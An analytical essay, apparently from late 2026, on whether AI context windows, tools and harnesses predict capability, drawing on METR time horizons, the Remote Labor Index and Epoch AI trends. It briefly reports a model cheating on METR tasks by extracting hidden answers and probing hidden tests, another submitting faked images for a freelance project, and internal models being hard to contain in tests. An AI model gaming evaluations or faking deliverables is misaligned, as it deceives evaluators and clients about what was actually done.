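More training tends to improve a model at almost everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic but not translation. A gain of 20 therefore doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also compared Toolformer with a weak baseline, GPT-3, which later research showed had too many weights for the amount of text it was trained on. A better-trained model might have matched Toolformer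 with much less than 20 times the compute.

The figures may not apply to current models, because they come from systems of 2023 and earlier and the researchers didn't know how the gains would change as models grew. OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute for its recent models, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for GPT-6 Astra.

The paper's prediction about who would make these improvements has held up better. Because the techniques are cheap, the researchers expected people outside the leading companies to use them to extend the best models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) supports this, describing "refinement loops" as the year's defining theme. In these loops, software has a system try a solution, checks the result and has it try again. Some entrants built such loops around commercial models that they could not retrain.

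In a more dramatic example from 2026, Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score from 30.16%, the official figure, to 99.95%. The company probably used the public games for the second score, which would exaggerate the gain. But even a much smaller gain would be a large improvement to a model whose weights the company could not change.

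### Access, training and harness

Tool access sets an upper limit on what a model can do. Without a browser, a model can answer a BrowseComp question only from memory, and without control of a computer it can't do an OSWorld task at all. Once a model has the tool, however, any further improvement must come from something other than access, as nearly all the improvement on BrowseComp from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra did.

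The rest has to come from better models, better settings or changes to the test. Training in tool use is harder to separate from a general increase in ability, but Humanity's Last Exam allows a partial check. If models were learning to get more out of their tools, the gap between their scores with and without tools should have widened. It was 11.0 points for GPT-5.2, 12.3 for GPT-5.4 and 10.8 for GPT-5.5. Scores rose by about 7 points both with and without tools, so the progress on this test came from general ability.

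Over the same releases, scores rose by 19 points on BrowseComp and 31 on OSWorld-Verified. General ability alone doesn't easily explain gains that large. Much of the increase probably came from sharper screenshots and from training the models to search persistently and operate a screen. A short exam question may need only one or two tool calls, which even GPT-5.2 could manage, but web research and computer use need dozens of calls in a sensible order.

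The harness seems to matter most when a model has to learn during the task. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to start over if it loses track of why it made its last move, however capable it is. Most exam questions involve far less history, so a harness that improves memory should add less there. The gain also depends on how bad the old setup was. GPT-5.3-Codex gained 9 points from clearer screenshots because the earlier setting hid part of the screen.

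## Do these trends predict what the next release can do?

Projections of the context window's length in 2026 range from a third of the actual figure to more than a hundred times it. Forecasts of capability have tended to be too low. Since March 2026, neither the API context window of OpenAI's main model nor its number of built-in tools has grown, but OpenAI's score on a test of real freelance projects has more than tripled.

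### Forecasts of the window

Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, the blogger Matt Rickard, in *The Context Length Observation*, proposed a counterpart to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He wrote that OpenAI's window had doubled every year on average, but he stated his law as a doubling every two years. The windows he listed grew faster than either rate:

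128,000 ÷ 512 = 250, or 7.97 doublings
65 months ÷ 7.97 doublings ≈ 8.2 months per doubling

Extending each rate for three years from GPT-4 Turbo gives very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | Window forecast for November 2026 | Compared with the actual 1,050,000 |
|---|---:|---|
| 24 months | 362,000 | 66% too low |
| 12 months | 1,024,000 | 2.5% too low |
| 8.2 months | 2.7 million | 2.6 times too high |

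Yearly doubling looks excellent largely because of the date of the comparison. In April 2025 it gave about 340,000 tokens, a third of what GPT-4.1 offered that month. The window then stopped growing, and the forecast caught up. With three rates tried, one was also likely to come close.

One of Rickard's reasons for expecting growth was mistaken. He thought FlashAttention had made the computation for attention grow only in proportion to length.

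In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the company's plans at a closed-door meeting. *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, a summary by participant Raza Habib, lists longer windows among the plans for 2023 and describes a million tokens as "plausible in the near future". The Decoder reported more firmly that Altman thought this length realistic that year. OpenAI's longest window was 128,000 tokens at the end of 2023 and reached a million 16 months later.

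Altman predicted the right length but got the date wrong, even though he knew the company's plans. A shortage of chips was already holding back the 32,768-token version of GPT-4. According to The Decoder, he also thought that going beyond a million tokens would first require solving the quadratic growth in attention's computation. OpenAI's window did stop at a million, but Google offered two million tokens in 2024, so a million was not a technical limit.

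#### Epoch AI's 30-fold growth per year

The forecast with the largest error used the best data. Epoch AI collected the context window lengths of 123 models from many developers, released between May 2023 and June 2025. It kept the models whose windows were among the ten longest on their release day, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date. The slope is equivalent to 30-fold growth per year, and release date accounts for 76% of the variation. Epoch AI refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, and 90% of the growth rates fell between 10-fold and 50-fold per year.

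Starting from a million tokens in June 2025, 17 months of growth gives:

At 30-fold per year: 1 million × 30^(17/12) ≈ 124 million tokens
At 10-fold per year: 1 million × 10^(17/12) ≈ 26 million tokens

GPT-6.2 Astra's window is about a twenty-fifth of the lower figure.

The main models from Google, Anthropic and xAI have also stayed near a million tokens, so the departure from Epoch AI's industry-wide trend is not limited to OpenAI. The longest window in the data is Llama 4 Scout's ten million tokens, from April 2025. Even 10-fold yearly growth from there would have produced a window of about 380 million tokens by November 2026, and no leading commercial model is close to that.

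Epoch AI's choice of models probably made its trend line too steep. Its data contain very few models from mid-2023, so Llama 2's 4,000-token window ranks among the ten longest of July 2023, even though Claude 2 came out that month with 100,000 tokens. From Claude 2 to Scout, the longest window grew about 14-fold per year. Without Scout, whose full window few customers could use, it grew about 5-fold per year up to June 2025.

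The interval of 10-fold to 50-fold comes from resampling, which measures how much the slope depends on which models are in the data. Resampling can't estimate how likely developers are to stop lengthening their context windows. That possibility was by far the largest source of error, and the interval was never meant to cover it.

Lately, a much simpler rule has done better: expect no change. Five of the six steps from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in the release table kept the same API window, and GPT-5.4 was the exception. The same rule would have failed at every step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 Turbo. The best single guess for the next release is 1,050,000 tokens, but a forecaster should allow for a jump. The last three substantial increases in OpenAI's longest window were 3.9-fold, 1.6-fold and 5.2-fold.

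### Forecasts about tools

At the meeting, Altman also reportedly said that OpenAI was still working out how ChatGPT Plus customers wanted to use plugins. Habib took this to mean that plugins lacked product-market fit (enough demand to succeed) and would not come to the API soon, according to Fortune (2023).

He was right about plugins, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2024. But OpenAI released function calling in the API eight days after Fortune's story, so anyone who took his forecast to mean that developers would get no outside tools that year would have been wrong.

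Rickard, in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, suggested that GPT-4 picked the wrong plugins or couldn't reliably chain several calls, an explanation that has held up better. He wasn't sure whether a bigger model or a more specialized one would fix this. OpenAI's answer was to train o3 to use tools, and it released the model 25 months after plugins.

Computer use developed in a similar order. GPT-5.4 passed the human score on OSWorld-Verified 14 months after Operator launched. These two cases suggest that models may need another year or two to use a new kind of tool well after OpenAI first releases it, but two cases are too few to predict a date.

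### METR's time horizon

To test whether context windows and tool use predict capability, a forecaster needs a separate measure of capability. One of the best known is METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the other tasks, it relies on estimates or test runs.
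2. The model attempts each task six times in a harness that gives it tools.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model's curve gives it an 80% chance on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on four-hour tasks. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it crosses 50% at the geometric mean of the two lengths:

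√(1 hour × 4 hours) = 2 hours

A time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people. Success rates vary among tasks of the same length, so an agent doesn't have a 50% chance on every task at its time horizon. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

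The measured horizons rose quickly and then became very uncertain. The figures for the Claude models come from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from METR:

| Model | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
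| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of the three figures for Sol robust. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

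The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's suite has 31 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, but without an upper limit, it would be hard to tell if a model were well ahead of the trend.

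#### Why the growth rate is more reliable

The rate of growth is steadier than the individual figures. The time horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, for models since 2023, METR's current fit puts the doubling time at about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimates every task's length by the same proportion, every model's horizon is too long by that proportion and the growth between models stays the same.

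Equal proportional growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete may still not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Including the easy stretch when estimating a doubling time can make later growth look like a slowdown.

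#### Forecasts that were too low

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a forecast based on the trend in January 2026. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours to allow for recent acceleration and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Growth from there would lead to about 38 hours by the end of December at the slower doubling time of 196 days, and about 70 hours at the 129-day one. In March, Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. The suite can't show by how much, because all of these year-end figures are above 16 hours.

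A forecast of how well models do without writing out any reasoning was also too low. Based on data up to April 2026, it predicted a time horizon of more than seven minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, puts Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though the model was near the limit of what the test could measure and the true figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour.

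Fast growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated 10-fold growth per year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. It expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, arguing that developers can increase reinforcement learning quickly only while it makes up a small part of their computing budget.

### The Remote Labor Index

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and software can check the results. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files. People then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

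The median freelance project in the test took a professional 11.5 hours, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon with cheating counted as failure. If time horizons carried over to freelance work, models of that generation should have completed about half of the projects. In the results published in July 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on those results, tasks that take people longer are consistently harder for AI in programming, but not on this test.

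The best score on the index has risen quickly. It was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and it later rose to 4.17% with Claude Opus 4.6. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra about 21%.

Some of the rise came from the setup. For the July runs, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other models up to $50. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's run after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the rest. The November runs may have used different settings again.

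The index is slow and expensive because it relies on human judges, and AI judges can't yet replace them. When the Center for AI Safety tried automatic grading, the AI judge overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model.

### Do windows and tools move before capability?

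The Remote Labor Index has results from three dates that can be set beside OpenAI's specifications:

| Date | API window of OpenAI's main model | Built-in API tools | OpenAI's score | Best score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | 400,000 | 6 | – | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 1,050,000 | 10 | 6.3% (GPT-5.5) | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | 1,050,000 | 10 | about 21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 41.3% |

The context window, the tool list and the best score all grew from October to July. That is weak evidence that they are connected, since almost everything about AI models grew during those months. The period from July to November is more informative because OpenAI's score more than tripled while the specifications didn't change.

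Specifications are also an unreliable guide to individual releases. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.1 despite its shorter window. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a longer window and new tools, and it made large gains on OSWorld-Verified and BrowseComp. A forecaster relying on specifications would have been right to expect a big improvement from that release. But they would have expected little from GPT-6 Astra in September, and would have missed its 23-point gain on AutomationBench and its much better search through long texts.

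Window length has therefore sometimes changed before capability, sometimes alongside it and sometimes in the opposite direction, so it is useless as a leading indicator. The list of available tools is a somewhat better one. Most of the tools that an agent needs for freelance work, such as code execution and computer use, were in the API by May 2025, well before any model could complete a fifth of the projects. These tools made the later gains possible, but their release did not indicate when the gains would come.

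### The case for watching specifications

Specifications are still the best guide to what a release can't do, such as read the lawyer's whole case file in one request or operate a design program. When a release removes such a limit, the success rate on the affected tasks can jump from zero to a useful level, which a trend line through past scores would not show.

Epoch AI makes a more ambitious case for long context. Current models don't retain what they learn on the job. With a long enough window, a model could keep months of work in view, including its own corrected mistakes, and learn from them without any change to its weights. Epoch AI estimates how much text this would take for an office worker:

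Reading: 30,000 tokens per day
Thinking, at the speed of speech for six hours: 60,000 tokens per day

If a day of work takes 90,000 tokens to record, GPT-6.2 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens holds about ten days, and 40 million tokens would hold more than a year. Recording the work as screenshots would take far more tokens, about ten billion for eight months.

The second part of the argument is that long contexts help with training. Reinforcement learning on a task that takes weeks needs very long attempts, and many of them, because a model may succeed only rarely. Long contexts also help models check long pieces of work and build new practice tasks. Epoch AI thinks this could lead to models that handle jobs lasting weeks or months.

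It also names several obstacles. A written record may leave out the tacit knowledge that matters most in a job. Models sometimes lose track of what they are doing well before the window is full. In one test, where they run a vending machine business, they suddenly start losing large sums. Long attempts also slow down research. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has pointed out that experiments are much harder to repeat and refine when a model takes three hours to respond.

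Epoch AI expected these gains to come soon if windows kept growing at even a fraction of their earlier pace. Windows stopped growing, but agents still took on longer jobs by using compaction, notes and subagents. This weakens the link between long windows and long tasks, but it doesn't refute the argument about training. OpenAI doesn't say how much text its models process in a training session, and it could be far more than the limit it offers customers. In that case, longer training sessions would improve the models without changing the advertised window.

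### Stronger models that companies have not released

The trends so far cover only models that companies chose to release. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and some want to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

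Even an ordinary release involves a delay. METR (2026) had written down its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23, and Anthropic published them on November 9, 47 days later. If time horizons double every 129 days, the best internal model's horizon would grow by almost 30% in that time:

2^(47/129) ≈ 1.29

A constant delay between building a model and releasing it shifts the public trend later without changing its slope. If the delay grows, the public trend flattens, and outsiders see a slowdown that isn't happening inside the company. They would then see a jump if the company released a model it had held back for six months. If the company kept its strongest models for internal use, public releases could stop tracking its internal progress, because the next one might be a weaker model that the company considers safe.

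Outsiders have little direct evidence about what goes on inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Forecasting OpenAI's next release therefore means guessing what the company will decide to release as well as what its technology can do. Recent release delays and changes to OpenAI's safety rules are relevant to the guess about its decision, but the size of the context window is not.

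### Measures for the next six to twelve months

For software work that a program can check, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is the best starting point. METR used it this way itself. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended the trend by six months to put an upper bound on what OpenAI might be able to do by then. The two doubling times give a range:

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
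|---|---:|---:|
| 196 days | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 129 days | 2.7 times | 7.1 times |

Recent forecasts were too low, which favors the faster rate. But predicting growth is safer than predicting a number of hours, because nobody has a reliable figure for the starting point. METR has also skipped some releases, including GPT-5.5.

The trend shouldn't be extended to other kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for reinforcement learning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time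 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Benchmark results also differ from data on work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections were converted from scores on another index into METR's units, so conversion error could explain part of the gap. But a gap this large is hard to attribute to conversion error alone, especially since METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work.

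The Remote Labor Index is the better guide to whole projects, though its results are hard to extrapolate. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a true interval scale, on which each step always means the same amount of improvement. The choice of scale then decides the forecast. If the best score's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% repeats over the next year, it could mean any of these:

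The same gain in points: 41.3 + 38.8 ≈ 80%
The same multiple of the odds of success: 0.70 × 27.4 ≈ 19 to 1, or 95%
The same multiple of the score: 41.3 × 16.5 ≈ 680%

The last is impossible, and the data don't settle the choice between the first two. A forecast for OpenAI's next model should start from GPT-6 Astra's 21%, not Fable 5.2's 41.3%, and the forecaster should check that the harness and budget stay the same.

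Epoch AI's tests on its own office tasks are a useful check for work that depends on judgment. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do jobs such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standards they apply to staff. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the standard for an employee, although they lead Epoch AI's general capability index.

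A model's context window and tools are worth checking last, once the other measures suggest that it could do the job. The purchasing manager needs to know whether the next model can search for copper prices in the product she pays for, and the lawyer needs to know whether it accepts 800,000 tokens in one request. OpenAI usually publishes this information on the day of release.
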